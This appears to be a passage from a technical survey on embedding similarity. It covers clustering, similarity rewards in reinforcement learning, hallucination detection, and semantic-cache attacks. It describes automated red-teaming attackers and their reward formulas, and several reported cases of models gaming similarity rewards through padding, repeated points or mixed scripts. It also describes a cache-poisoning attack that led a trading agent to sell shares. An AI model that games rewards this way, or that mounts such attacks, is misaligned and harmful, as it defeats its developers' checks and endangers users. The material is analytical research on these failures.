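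Some clustering methods don't force every item into a group. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) describes HDBSCAN, which groups items in dense regions and leaves the rest ungrouped, but its results are less repeatable than those of k-means. Tamkin and colleagues tried other methods but kept k-means for the first grouping, because conversations vary continuously and don't fall into clearly separate clusters. K-means may be reasonable for an overview of how people use a product, but an investigator looking for unusual misuse may care most about the items that a method like HDBSCAN would leave ungrouped.

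### Categories written by people or language models

A language model can also create the categories and sort texts into them without embeddings. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that does this. A model summarises each text and lists keywords, proposes topics from the most common keywords, and assigns each summary to a topic or to "Other". The researchers compared the system with URANIA, a version of Clio that adds random noise to limit how much any one text can affect the result.

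Judges could spot a text from the wrong group about equally well with both systems, but they matched texts to the group descriptions much better with CALLIOPE. Its advantage therefore seems to come more from the descriptions than from the grouping. CALLIOPE cost about $175 on one dataset, compared with $40 for URANIA.

Other comparisons also favour language models, though not consistently. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) reports that its language-model method did best on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, a set of newsgroup posts, k-means on embeddings from a large language model had a higher ARI (0.49 against 0.46) and cost only $0.39. In *SC-Taxo* (2026), three methods in which a language model creates the categories directly scored between 35.4 and 51.6 out of 100 for agreement with reference categories, while two methods that start from embeddings scored 44.7 and 49.8.

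Combining embeddings with a language model can make the choice of encoder less important. In *RAILS* (2026), embeddings only suggest possible groups, and a language model makes the decision. Switching between three encoders changed the average agreement with the reference categories by less than one point out of 100, while switching between language models changed it by up to 11 points.

Language models can also create too many categories. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compared model-generated categories for software-engineering data with human-written ones. One method, TnT-LLM, recovered many of the human categories, but on one dataset it produced more than three times as many as people had. Splitting a harm this finely could push each part below a minimum cluster size.

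*AI in the Enterprise* (2026) describes how Microsoft merged categories that TnT-LLM had found in WildChat with categories from product managers, then had a language model classify conversations with its Copilot assistant. Fixed categories make it easier to compare counts over time, but a new kind of misuse may not fit any of them. An analyst could add an "Other" category and cluster only the conversations that end up there.

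## Using similarity as a reward in training

In the uses described so far, similarity scores sort existing texts, but in reinforcement learning they influence what a model learns to write. The model produces an output, a program assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely.

Developers use similarity to reward a model either for staying close to a reference, such as a human translation (a closeness reward), or for moving away from its own earlier outputs so that it produces more variety (a novelty reward). A closeness reward fails when the encoder places a bad output near the reference, as it often does with a negated sentence. A model can also earn a novelty reward without producing a new idea, because the encoder can place a full restatement far from the original.

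### Why training makes a flawed score worse

Most of a moderation filter's errors occur by chance, unless someone is trying to deceive it. Training a model on a reward systematically makes some errors more common, because it reinforces any output that scores too high. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs exploit an error in the reward, and each round of training doubles the odds of such outputs. The odds start at 1 to 99. After seven rounds they are 128 to 99, so 56% of the outputs exploit the error. A developer who had tested the reward on the model's original outputs would have found it wrong in only 1% of cases.

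This can happen with any imperfect reward. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained one language model to provoke toxic responses from another, with a classifier deciding what counted as toxic. One version trained only for this goal, with no similarity score in its reward. It succeeded in 88.5% of its attempts according to that classifier, but a second classifier, not used in training, found far fewer successes.

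To limit how much a model exploits errors in the similarity score, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the starting model. A strong penalty reduces this exploitation but also limits how much the model can learn.

### Two rewards for variety

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is an example of automated red teaming, in which developers train an "attacker" model to find prompts that make a target model misbehave. An attacker rewarded only for success tends to find a few prompts that work and repeat them, so it misses most of the target's weaknesses.

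Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added novelty to the reward. For a prompt x that draws a response y, the attacker receives:

reward = R(y) − β × D − λ₀ × log π(x) + λ₁ × B_words(x) + λ₂ × B_cos(x)

R(y) is a classifier's toxicity score for the response. D is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The term with log π(x), where π(x) is the probability of the attacker writing x, favours prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write. B_words is lower the more runs of words x shares with earlier prompts, and B_cos does the same with embeddings:

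B_cos(x) = − sum over all earlier prompts x′ of cos(x, x′)

The Greek letters are weights the developer chooses. With this reward, the attacker found at least as many effective prompts as an attacker trained only for success, and its prompts were more varied. But Hong and colleagues measured variety by shared wording and embedding distance, the same two kinds of measure the attacker had trained on.

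OpenAI's method uses both kinds of similarity reward. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, first had a language model generate many different goals, each with an example prompt. The attacker then made five attempts at each goal during training, with this reward:

reward = success × closeness × novelty × length

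Closeness is the cosine similarity between the first attempt and the example, rescaled. It keeps attempts at different goals from becoming alike. Novelty applies from the second attempt on, and depends only on the most similar earlier attempt at the same goal:

novelty = 1 − highest cosine between the new attempt and any earlier one

Multiplying the parts prevents the attacker from neglecting one of them. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as scores of 0.5 and 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

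All attempts at one goal share a topic, which could dominate the cosine, so Beutel and colleagues found the directions in which the embeddings of the example prompts vary and removed them before computing novelty. They treat the remainder as the style of the attempt. For example, if an embedding's first number reflects the goal and its second reflects the style, two attempts at (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, and the second attempt has a novelty of 0.2. Removing the first number leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions, so the novelty rises to 2.

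#### What the attackers learned

Beutel and colleagues compared several rewards in attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. Both diversity scores come from cosine similarity, and higher scores mean more variety.

| Reward | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward from Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's reward, without novelty | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
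| With novelty, whole embedding | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| With novelty, style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Each of the last two versions scored highest on the measure it was trained on, although the gap in overall diversity is well within the variation between runs. The curiosity reward appeared to produce some variety because the encoder registered differences that a reader would hardly notice. When Beutel and colleagues read the prompts, they found them fairly uniform.

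The attackers also learned to add arbitrary text to a prompt, which moves its embedding away from earlier ones and earns a novelty reward without changing the attack. Beutel and colleagues therefore added the length term to penalise long prompts. The term removes the easiest form of padding, but an attacker could still earn the reward by replacing one irrelevant phrase with another of the same length.

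Another failure had little to do with embeddings. The success score was the average of two parts, one for achieving the assigned goal and one for drawing any unsafe response. The attackers mostly learned to do the second. Those trained with the novelty reward achieved the assigned goal in only 3% of attempts, compared with 15% for those trained without it. Training therefore lost most of the variety of goals that the method starts with.

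### Why an average over history rewards repetition

Zhao and colleagues found a flaw in the curiosity reward that grows as training goes on. Suppose an attacker has written 10,000 prompts and then writes an unusual one, whose average cosine with the others is 0.2. If it writes exactly the same prompt again, the history contains one perfect match, and the average becomes:

(10,000 × 0.2 + 1) / 10,001 = 0.20008

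The second copy earns almost the same reward as the first. If an ordinary prompt has an average cosine of 0.4 with the history, repeating the outlier still earns much more reward than writing a new ordinary prompt. Each copy slightly raises the outlier's average cosine and lowers that of ordinary prompts, because they are far from the outlier. The two averages meet at 0.36, after about 2,500 copies.

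Hong and colleagues' published formula sums the similarities, while Zhao and colleagues describe them as an average. The difference doesn't affect this argument. At any moment, all candidate prompts are compared with the same history, so dividing every sum by the same number doesn't change how the prompts rank.

Comparing a prompt only with its nearest predecessor removes the gain immediately, because an exact copy has a cosine of 1 with the original. Zhao and colleagues use the 16 nearest earlier prompts:

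B(x) = − (1/16) × sum over the 16 nearest earlier prompts x′ of cos(x, x′)

With 16 neighbours, the reward takes a little longer to fall. If the outlier's nearest neighbours have an average similarity of 0.5 to it, the first copy raises the average only to about 0.53. After 16 copies, still far fewer than 2,500, the history holds 16 identical prompts, and another copy gets the lowest possible reward.

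In plots of the embeddings, the curiosity reward's prompts drifted mainly in one direction during training, as expected from an attacker that keeps returning to an outlier. DiveR-CT's prompts covered the space more evenly. Zhao and colleagues also trained versions of their method that differ only in how many earlier prompts they compare. The table includes two Vendi scores, one computed from embeddings and one from runs of words. A Vendi score estimates how many effectively different items a set contains. Higher values are better in every column.

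| Earlier prompts compared | Average embedding distance | Vendi, embeddings | Vendi, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.896 |
| Nearest 16 | 0.391 | 0.123 | 0.964 |
| Nearest 1 | 0.388 | 0.113 | 0.899 |

The version that compared with the whole history had the highest average distance, the measure it was trained on, but less variety by the other two measures. The differences are small given only three runs per version, and most are within the margin of error. The mathematical argument is stronger evidence for using neighbours than this experiment is.

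The full DiveR-CT method had a clearer lead over the curiosity reward, with an embedding-based Vendi score of 0.123 compared with 0.084 when both had a success rate of about 69%. But DiveR-CT also differs in requiring the average toxicity score to reach a set level rather than maximising it, which leaves the attacker more room to optimise for variety. Adding only the 16-neighbour reward to the curiosity method gave a score of 0.102, at a lower success rate. The same small encoder supplied both the reward and these scores, so a reader may not notice some of the improvement.

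Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, rebuilt both methods on the same training code, and DiveR-CT again performed better. They also warn against using the novelty rewards recorded during training to measure variety. Those rewards compare each prompt only with earlier ones, so an early prompt may have scored as novel even if thousands of later prompts resemble it. Zheng and colleagues instead recompute each prompt's novelty against the complete set at the end, and exclude gibberish, which would otherwise be an easy way to score as novel.

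### Paying for closeness to a reference text

Similarity rewards appeal to developers because a task may have many good answers but only one reference answer. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the reference word by word. With a similarity reward, a good paraphrase can also score well.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used such a reward to teach a small Qwen3 model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. The "alignment tax" in the title is the loss of existing abilities when a model learns new ones. After a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, the model received this reward for an output whose embedding had cosine s with that of the reference:

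similarity reward = 0 if s ≤ τ, otherwise (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

The threshold τ is set at roughly the quality the model had already reached. With τ = 0.6, an output with a similarity of 0.6 gets a reward of 0, one with 0.8 gets 0.5, and a perfect match gets 1. The threshold prevents the model from being rewarded for outputs that merely share the reference's topic.

Because the encoder is multilingual, an output that mixes Tibetan and Chinese can still lie near the reference and earn a high similarity reward, and the model often produced such mixtures during training. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a simple check of which script the characters belong to. An output scores 1 if its language is consistent and 0 if it is mixed, and the total reward is 1.5 times the similarity reward plus this score. In a version that also rewarded shared wording, removing the script check cut the final similarity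 to the references from 0.62 to 0.23.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model in the ordinary way on all the data. They used standard translation and headline scores to measure wording overlap, had GPT-5.2 choose the better of two outputs, and tested how well each model could still answer questions about Chinese texts.

| Task and training | Wording overlap | Similarity to reference | Preferred by GPT-5.2 | Chinese reading test |
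|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.83 | 59.2% | 41.8 |
| Translation, similarity reward | 0.45 | 0.72 | 33.5% | 47.0 |
| Headlines, fine-tuning | 0.31 | 0.65 | 35.1% | 44.2 |
| Headlines, similarity reward | 0.25 | 0.64 | 51.2% | 45.1 |

The similarity reward did better on headlines, where many answers can be good, and worse on translation, where fewer can. This makes sense for a reward that doesn't penalize paraphrase but can also fail to penalize small errors of meaning.

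The model trained on similarity scored lower on similarity than the one trained to copy the references. Training had therefore not raised its score very far, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of longer or stronger training. The similarity-trained model's better result on the Chinese reading test may not come from the reward. Ordinary fine-tuning used a learning rate 40 times as high and made three passes through the data instead of one, and larger changes to a model usually make it forget more.

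### Credit for tasks that an agent has not completed

A sequence of actions is harder to score than a sentence, because doing most of a task may be worth nothing. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn to play games by following written instructions. The games give points only for reaching distant goals, so developers add a reward for following the instructions. A vision-language model embeds the instruction and the agent's recent behaviour on screen, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

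Huang and colleagues describe two ways cosine similarity can give an agent false credit. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, an agent that only picks up the tool can score high. If a safety procedure is to turn off a machine and then maintain it, an agent that does the maintenance first can score about as well as one that follows the procedure. To test this, they altered matching pairs of behaviour and instruction so that they no longer matched, by cutting one side short, swapping the order of two steps, reversing the recorded behaviour or negating the instruction. The models still gave the altered pairs high scores. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the first task is to fetch a key, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

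The table gives the scores of agents trained with different additional rewards. An agent gets the exploration reward when it reaches an unfamiliar situation, regardless of the instructions. The corrected version of cosine is explained below.

| Additional reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Cosine | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
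| Corrected cosine | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Exploration and corrected cosine | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Agents with the cosine reward scored 41% lower on average than those with the exploration reward, and agents with a second design, which used only the current frame, scored 49% lower. Agents with no additional reward scored only 28% lower, so rewarding agents for following instructions, as measured by cosine, made them perform worse than adding no reward.

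False rewards probably do more damage than missing ones, because they give an agent a reason to stay where it is, whereas an agent that misses a reward keeps searching. Huang and colleagues tested this by corrupting a perfect reward, and found that removing some of the true rewards hurt agents less than adding small false rewards in part of the map. The comparison is uneven, though, because a given percentage of the map may contain many more places than the same percentage of the goals.

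The correction limits rewards in two ways. First, the agent receives a reward of 1 only once per instruction, and only if the similarity passes a cutoff that most genuine successes reach. Second, the reward shrinks the more often the encoder has classified the instruction as fulfilled. If it did so in 30% of the previous round's time steps, the reward for that instruction is 0.7. This penalises suspiciously easy rewards without anyone having to identify the error behind them.

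The correction raised scores in Minigrid, a navigation game, and helped greatly in *Montezuma's Revenge* when combined with an exploration reward. In Crafter, a survival game, agents with both rewards still scored a third lower than those with the exploration reward alone. The cutoff and the discount reduce false credit, but the encoder still can't detect whether the agent has finished the task. Huang and colleagues chose unusually hard games with few rewards, and they acknowledge that credit for partial success may be useful elsewhere.

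### Crediting each step only once

Some partial credit is valuable. If an agent completes nine steps correctly and fails at the tenth, training on the outcome alone discourages all ten. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, recover credit for the nine by comparing failed attempts with a successful attempt at the same task:

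1. The agent makes several attempts, and the software takes the longest successful one as the reference.
2. A cross-encoder scores each step of a failed attempt against each step of the reference.
3. A failed step earns credit if its best eligible match passes a cutoff and lies further along the reference than any step already credited.
4. The software adds the credit to that step's reward but still counts the whole attempt as a failure.

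For a match with score m, the credit is (m − λ) / (1 − λ), or 0 if m is below λ. This has the same form as the thresholded reward for Tibetan. The important difference is that the third step gives credit for each reference step at most once, so an agent that opens the same cupboard five times gets credit for one opening.

On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded on 93.7% of tasks, compared with 86.7% when trained with the method that Xu and colleagues built on. Without the rule against repeated credit, it succeeded on 90.1%. The rule seemed to help most on harder tasks, such as those involving two objects, where success fell from 90.9% to 77.8% without it. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the overall result with the rule varied by about four points between runs, so the size of the rule's effect is uncertain.

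Moving forward along the reference prevents the software from rewarding the agent repeatedly, but it doesn't check that the agent acted in the right order. By default, the software considers the steps of a failed attempt in a different order from the one in which the agent took them. For example, if the reference is "turn off the machine, then maintain it" and the agent does the maintenance first, both steps still earn credit if the software considers the switching-off first. Considering steps in their original order would deny credit to the late switching-off, but it lowered the overall success rate to 90.4%, because early, routine steps then used up much of the reference.

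The scores come from a cross-encoder, so the results support the rule but not the use of embeddings. Xu and colleagues saw no clear improvement in early tests on mathematics and code, and they suspect that the cross-encoder can't distinguish a correct step in a derivation from a slightly wrong one.

### The same gaming with a language model as judge

A more capable judge of similarity can also be exploited. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers to a question, write a critique and choose the better answer. Models often make the right choice for bad reasons, so Wang and colleagues added a reward for critiques that resemble those written by people. To measure the resemblance, a prompted language model listed the points in the model's critique and the human one and identified which ones matched.

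The first reward was recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to write far too many points, because each extra point might match one of the critic's and none could lower the score. The reward rose while benchmark performance fell.

Switching to F1, which also penalises points without a match, removed that incentive. But after longer training the model began repeating identical points, its responses became extremely long, and it chose the better answer less often. Repetition could raise F1 if the judge counted every copy. Suppose a person made two points, and the model makes one of them plus two irrelevant ones. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.4. If the model writes the good point ten times, precision rises to 10/12 and F1 to 0.63. Wang and colleagues gave the reward to any critique with an F1 above 0.5, so the repetition would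 be enough to get it. They responded by instructing the judge to check for repeated points first.

A measure's accuracy on ordinary examples didn't predict how well it would resist exploitation as a training reward. Before training, Wang and colleagues tested several measures on 49 hand-labelled critiques. The most accurate was a version of recall with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, which was right 94% of the time. The F1 measure they adopted, with a cheaper judge, was right 86% of the time. The critiques came from models that had not yet learned to exploit the reward, so they included few of the kind that later caused problems.

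### Which failures come from embeddings

Some of the failures would remain even if a perfect judge of whether two texts mean the same thing replaced the encoder. Averaging over a long history would still reward an attacker for repeating an outlier. The judge would still approve a mixture of Tibetan and Chinese, since it can carry the right meaning. Recall would still favour critiques that list every conceivable point. To fix these failures, developers have to change the reward formula or add a separate check.

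A perfect judge would avoid other failures. It would give no credit for padding, would not mistake superficial changes for variety, and would recognise when an agent had reversed the order of two steps or done the opposite of its instructions. These errors come from the measure itself, but they aren't unique to embeddings. A score based on shared words would also treat padding as novelty.

Cosine similarity gives an unfinished task a high score because the behaviour and the instruction have much in common, and even a perfect measure of similarity might reasonably do the same. The reward should depend on whether the agent has finished, rather than on how much its behaviour resembles the instruction. In a game or a simulated household, software can often check this directly, for example by testing whether the agent holds the key or the apple is in the fridge.

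## Checking an answer against its source

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model, which should base its answer on them. The model may still change or invent facts, an error known as hallucination. A checker therefore has to decide whether the documents support the answer. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) gives a language-model judge a strict definition of support, under which the document must state or directly imply every fact in a statement.

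Embedding-based checkers measure closeness instead, on the assumption that a faithful answer lies nearer its source than a false one does. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, list this approach among five main types of hallucination detection and call it robust in capturing differences in meaning, though weaker on unfamiliar subjects and in languages with little data. Developers make a similar assumption when they compare answers with a reference text. *CRISS* (2026), a study of a chatbot for cancer registrars, reports an average cosine similarity to the reference answers of 0.496 for its best system and 0.329 for a baseline. The best system's answers resemble the references more, but these scores don't measure how many of the answers are right.

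### Why a false answer can lie close to the source

Suppose a document states that season 14 of the TV series *Grey's Anatomy* has 24 episodes, and a model answers "23 episodes". *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses this error to show how a score based on shared words can accept a wrong answer. Encoders have much the same problem, because the right and wrong answers differ by a single digit and Deng and colleagues found that embeddings capture numbers poorly.

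Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, traces the problem to contrastive training, which gives similar embeddings to texts that appear in similar contexts, whether or not they are true. "Canberra" and "Sydney" both fit the question "What is the capital of Australia?", so their embeddings lie in the same region. Marín treats this explanation as a working hypothesis and has not proved it for every encoder.

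Cosine similarity is also symmetric, whereas support runs from the source to the answer. A ten-page report can support a one-line answer that resembles very little of it. An answer that copies a paragraph but changes one date closely resembles the paragraph, even though the paragraph doesn't support the new date. A faithful answer can therefore have a lower similarity to its source than a false one.

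### Setting the cutoff by conformal calibration

Sinha tested how many faithful answers a detector flags by mistake when it is set to catch nearly all false ones. The main detector averages three scores, and a higher average means the answer is more likely to be false. The first score is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer's embedding and that of any retrieved document. The second comes from a natural language inference (NLI) model, and the third measures how many words in the answer have no similar word in the documents.

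Conformal calibration then sets the cutoff:

1. The developer collects n answers known to be false and scores them.
2. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. The developer chooses α, the share of false answers the checker may miss.
4. The cutoff is the score at position (n + 1) × α, rounded to a whole number.
5. The checker flags every new answer that scores at least as high as the cutoff.

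With 99 false answers and α = 5%, the cutoff is the fifth-lowest score. The 99 scores leave 100 gaps, including the ones below the lowest score and above the highest, and a new false answer's score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Five of the gaps lie below the cutoff, so the checker misses 5% of false answers. This guarantee holds only if new false answers are of the same kind as those used for calibration. It also doesn't limit false alarms, since a checker that flagged every answer would still meet it.

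The table shows Sinha's results with α = 5%.

| Test set | Origin of the false answers | False answers caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped between questions on similar topics | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Written by six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

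Sinha uses the term "semantic illusion" for the failure on model-written errors, where the false answers keep the topic and style of faithful ones and differ only in their facts. Catching 95% of the false answers required a cutoff of 0.474 on the swapped answers and 0.060 on HaluEval, where that cutoff also flagged every faithful answer.

Some of the three failures are measured better than others. About 92% of the 238 WikiBio texts contain errors, so the 50% figure comes from at most about 20 faithful texts. RAGTruth had 65 faithful test answers, which gives a confidence interval of 77% to 95%.

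### Whether the fault lies in embeddings

Sinha also ran other methods on HaluEval. Each had a cutoff calibrated to catch 95% of false answers, except GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model used as a judge.

| Method | False answers caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-base embeddings | 94.3% | 100% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 94.9% | 100% |
| Cross-encoder | 94.9% | 99% |
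| One NLI model | 94.2% | 100% |
| Two NLI models combined | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67.0% | 7% |

The judge had far fewer false alarms partly because it had an easier task, catching two thirds of the false answers instead of 95%. The easier task doesn't fully explain its advantage over embeddings, because Sinha estimates that embeddings would still flag about 78% of faithful answers if they too had to catch only two thirds of the false ones. Sinha gives no such estimate for the two combined NLI models, so the judge's lead over them is less certain. In the paper's appendix, the judge's false positive rate is 11% instead of 7%.

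The cross-encoder did almost as badly as the embeddings, so encoding the two texts separately can't be the only problem. This cross-encoder is a reranker, which search systems use to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query. A false answer can be just as relevant as a true one. The NLI models have a more suitable task, but one of them used alone did no better than embeddings. Many correct answers in question-answering sets are only a name or a number, which is not a claim that a document can entail.

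#### The reported overlap does not fit the error rates

Sinha attributes the false alarms to overlap between the scores of false and faithful answers. But the reported overlap is lowest on HaluEval, where the false alarms are worst. It is 28% there, compared with 41% on RAGTruth and 68% on WikiBio. If the HaluEval scores formed two bell curves of equal width with that overlap, a cutoff that caught 95% of false answers would flag about 31% of faithful ones.

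The averages and spreads in the same paper suggest a much larger overlap. False HaluEval answers scored 0.332 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14, and faithful ones scored 0.302, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Bell curves with these values overlap by about 89%. They would put 97% of false answers and 98% of faithful ones above the cutoff of 0.060, which is close to the reported error rates. The 28% figure is probably a mistake or a different kind of measure, but the error rates are plausible.

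On HaluEval, the detector was worse than chance at every cutoff Sinha tried. With α = 20%, it caught 80.6% of false answers but also flagged 90.2% of faithful ones. Flagging 80.6% of all answers at random would have caught about as many false answers with fewer false alarms. Among the answers the detector rated safest, false ones outnumbered faithful ones by about two to one.

#### What the test sets contain

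Answer length, rather than the subtlety of the errors, may explain part of this pattern. Each HaluEval question comes with a passage, a right answer and a false one (*CHORD*, 2026). *The Illusion of Progress* shows that the false answers tend to be longer. A full sentence that repeats terms from the passage can be more similar to it in embedding space than a correct answer of one or two words.

Sinha describes the HaluEval errors as real hallucinations, but ChatGPT wrote them on instruction. Marín argues that such text carries traces of the instruction, which a detector can recognize without detecting falsehood. One of Marín's scores divides the angle between the answer and the question by the angle between the answer and the passage. On HaluEval, it reached an AUROC of 0.823 with BGE-base, the encoder Sinha used. The plain cosine similarity between answer and question reached 0.941 with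 another encoder. Contrary to Sinha's conclusion, embeddings therefore contain information that separates true from false answers on this benchmark.

The two studies' findings about the errors also conflict. Sinha read 30 errors and classed 87% as subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. In Marín's sample, the right and false answers to the same question had an average cosine of only 0.10 under all-mpnet, about what you would expect from unrelated texts. The two researchers may have prepared the data differently.

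Marín had a person answer 212 questions from memory, without knowing the answers, to avoid the traces of instruction. The right answer was closer to the question than the invented one in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the encoder, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval and 50% for guessing. This share rose to 88% for questions about how things work, where the person borrowed terms from a neighbouring subject, but fell to 57% for technical questions whose answers follow a fixed pattern. On TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions, the AUROC was only 0.365, so the false answers were usually closer to the question. An NLI model did worse, at 0.311. These tests had no source document, so they show how well closeness to a question indicates truth, not how well closeness to a source indicates support.

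Kersting and colleagues found a similar drop from artificial to natural errors when they checked statements against US federal regulations. Their software finds the stored sentences nearest to a new one, averages the vectors from each to the sentence that follows it, and scores how far the new text departs from that average. On artificial rewrites, this score had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.919 for plain cosine similarity. Some of those rewrites were easy to recognise, such as one that turned a rule about fees into a sentence about "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances".

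They then had a small language model answer questions about the regulations without access to the text. The score averaged 1.23 for supported answers and 1.58 for contradicted ones, with medians of 1.06 and 1.40. When they set aside the least certain half of the answers, the F1 was 0.84, compared with about 0.86 for plain cosine. Neither result is impressive, because 714 of the 829 answers were wrong and flagging all 829 would give an F1 of 0.93.

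### Comparing several answers with one another

Embeddings do much better at a related task that involves no source, which is measuring how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. A model that doesn't know an answer often gives a different one each time. Earlier methods used an NLI model to compare every pair of answers. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the NLI model with an encoder.

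Their software samples ten answers, puts the question in front of each, and embeds them. It then gives each pair of embeddings a weight:

w = e^(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. At the chosen value, σ = 0.1, two embeddings of length 1 have a weight of 0.37 if their cosine is 0.99 and below 0.01 if it is 0.95, so answers count as agreeing only if their embeddings are nearly identical.

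The weights form a table W. The software subtracts W from a table D that has the row totals of W on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and computes the matrix exponential K = e^(−0.3(D − W)), known as a heat kernel. An entry of K is large if two answers are linked directly or through other answers. After rescaling K so that its diagonal adds up to 1, the software computes the entropy from its eigenvalues λ:

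entropy = − sum of λ × log λ

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 1.30, two unrelated groups of five identical answers give 2.04, and ten unrelated answers give 2.30. When the value is high, the model is probably guessing.

Sankalpana and colleagues tested six language models on five question sets, 30 combinations in all. The embedding version of the method had an average AUROC of 0.793 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.766 for the NLI version and 0.792 for semantic entropy, an older method that uses NLI to group answers by meaning. The embedding version beat the NLI version in all 24 combinations without arithmetic. In the six with arithmetic, it lost five and tied one, which fits the weakness of encoders with numbers.

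The average result supports replacing NLI with embeddings for short factual answers, but it doesn't show that embeddings are better. The researchers chose σ from seven values using the same datasets on which they report results. At σ = 0.2, the average would have been about 0.77, no better than the NLI version. Embeddings could also be less reliable for longer answers, because a width σ that accepts only near-copies would count rewordings as disagreement.

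### Agreement is not support

An encoder has to place "Canberra" closer to the document than "Sydney" to check an answer against a source, but to measure agreement it only has to separate the two answers, whichever is right. The answers also share a question, a format and usually a similar length, so most of the remaining distance between them comes from their content. A difference too small to stand out against a whole document can be large enough to detect between two answers, especially with a narrow σ.

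Agreement among a model's answers can't replace a check against the source. Suppose a museum's website gives its opening time as 10 o'clock, but a model learned from older text that it opens at 9. If the model answers "9 o'clock" ten times, the entropy is at its minimum even though the website doesn't support the answer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects such repeated errors. They sampled 15 answers per question, in addition to the model's most likely one, and separated errors that stayed the same in every sample from errors that varied. Across four models and two question sets, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated ones. The low scores for repeated errors follow almost by definition, since identical answers leave no disagreement to measure. The more worrying result is that larger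 models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

A second model can catch some of these errors. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 repeated a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal vectors of the answering model, and adding a classifier for a second model raised the AUROC on repeated errors by 0.01 to 0.10. But neither model reads the source, so both could repeat the museum's old opening time.

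## Deliberate manipulation of similarity scores

Most of the error rates in the previous sections were measured on texts that weren't written to mislead an encoder. An attacker can try many inputs and keep the ones that work, so a tool can fail more often under attack than those rates indicate.

Attackers may want dissimilar texts to score as similar, so that a system gives their text to someone who asked about something else. Or they may want similar texts to score as dissimilar, so that a harmful prompt is no longer close to the examples in a filter's library.

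### The conflict inside a semantic cache

The semantic caches mentioned earlier save computation by reusing a stored answer when a new question is similar to an earlier one. Many customers may share one cache, so an answer that one person provoked can reach another.

*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a semantic cache with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text into a short code. Changing a single bit of the input should flip about half the bits of the code, a property called the avalanche effect. Similar texts then have unrelated codes, which makes it very hard to construct a text that shares a code with another (a collision). A semantic cache needs the opposite property, locality, because it saves work only if similar questions, such as "How do I reset my password?" and "How can I reset my password?", lead to the same entry. It therefore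 can't resist collisions by scattering similar inputs.

The study also proves a lower bound on wrong matches:

share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − (share of questions the stored answer fits) / (share of questions that match)

If a stored answer fits 3% of incoming questions but 4% match it, at least a quarter of the matches are wrong. This minimum is 0 if the cache matches only questions the answer fits, so it doesn't prove that every cache can be attacked. The conflict rules out the protection that hash functions have, but it doesn't rule out checking each match more carefully.

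In tests with 50 ordinary questions, the attack made a cache return a planted entry 86.9% of the time. The rate was 80.6% on Amazon's commercial service and 88.3% on Microsoft's. Attacks prepared on one encoder worked on a different one 50% to 87% of the time, so keeping the encoder secret offers limited protection. The damage can be worse when an agent reuses stored actions. In one demonstration, a user asked a trading agent about market news, and the agent placed an order to sell 5,000 shares.

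### Defences for caches and their costs

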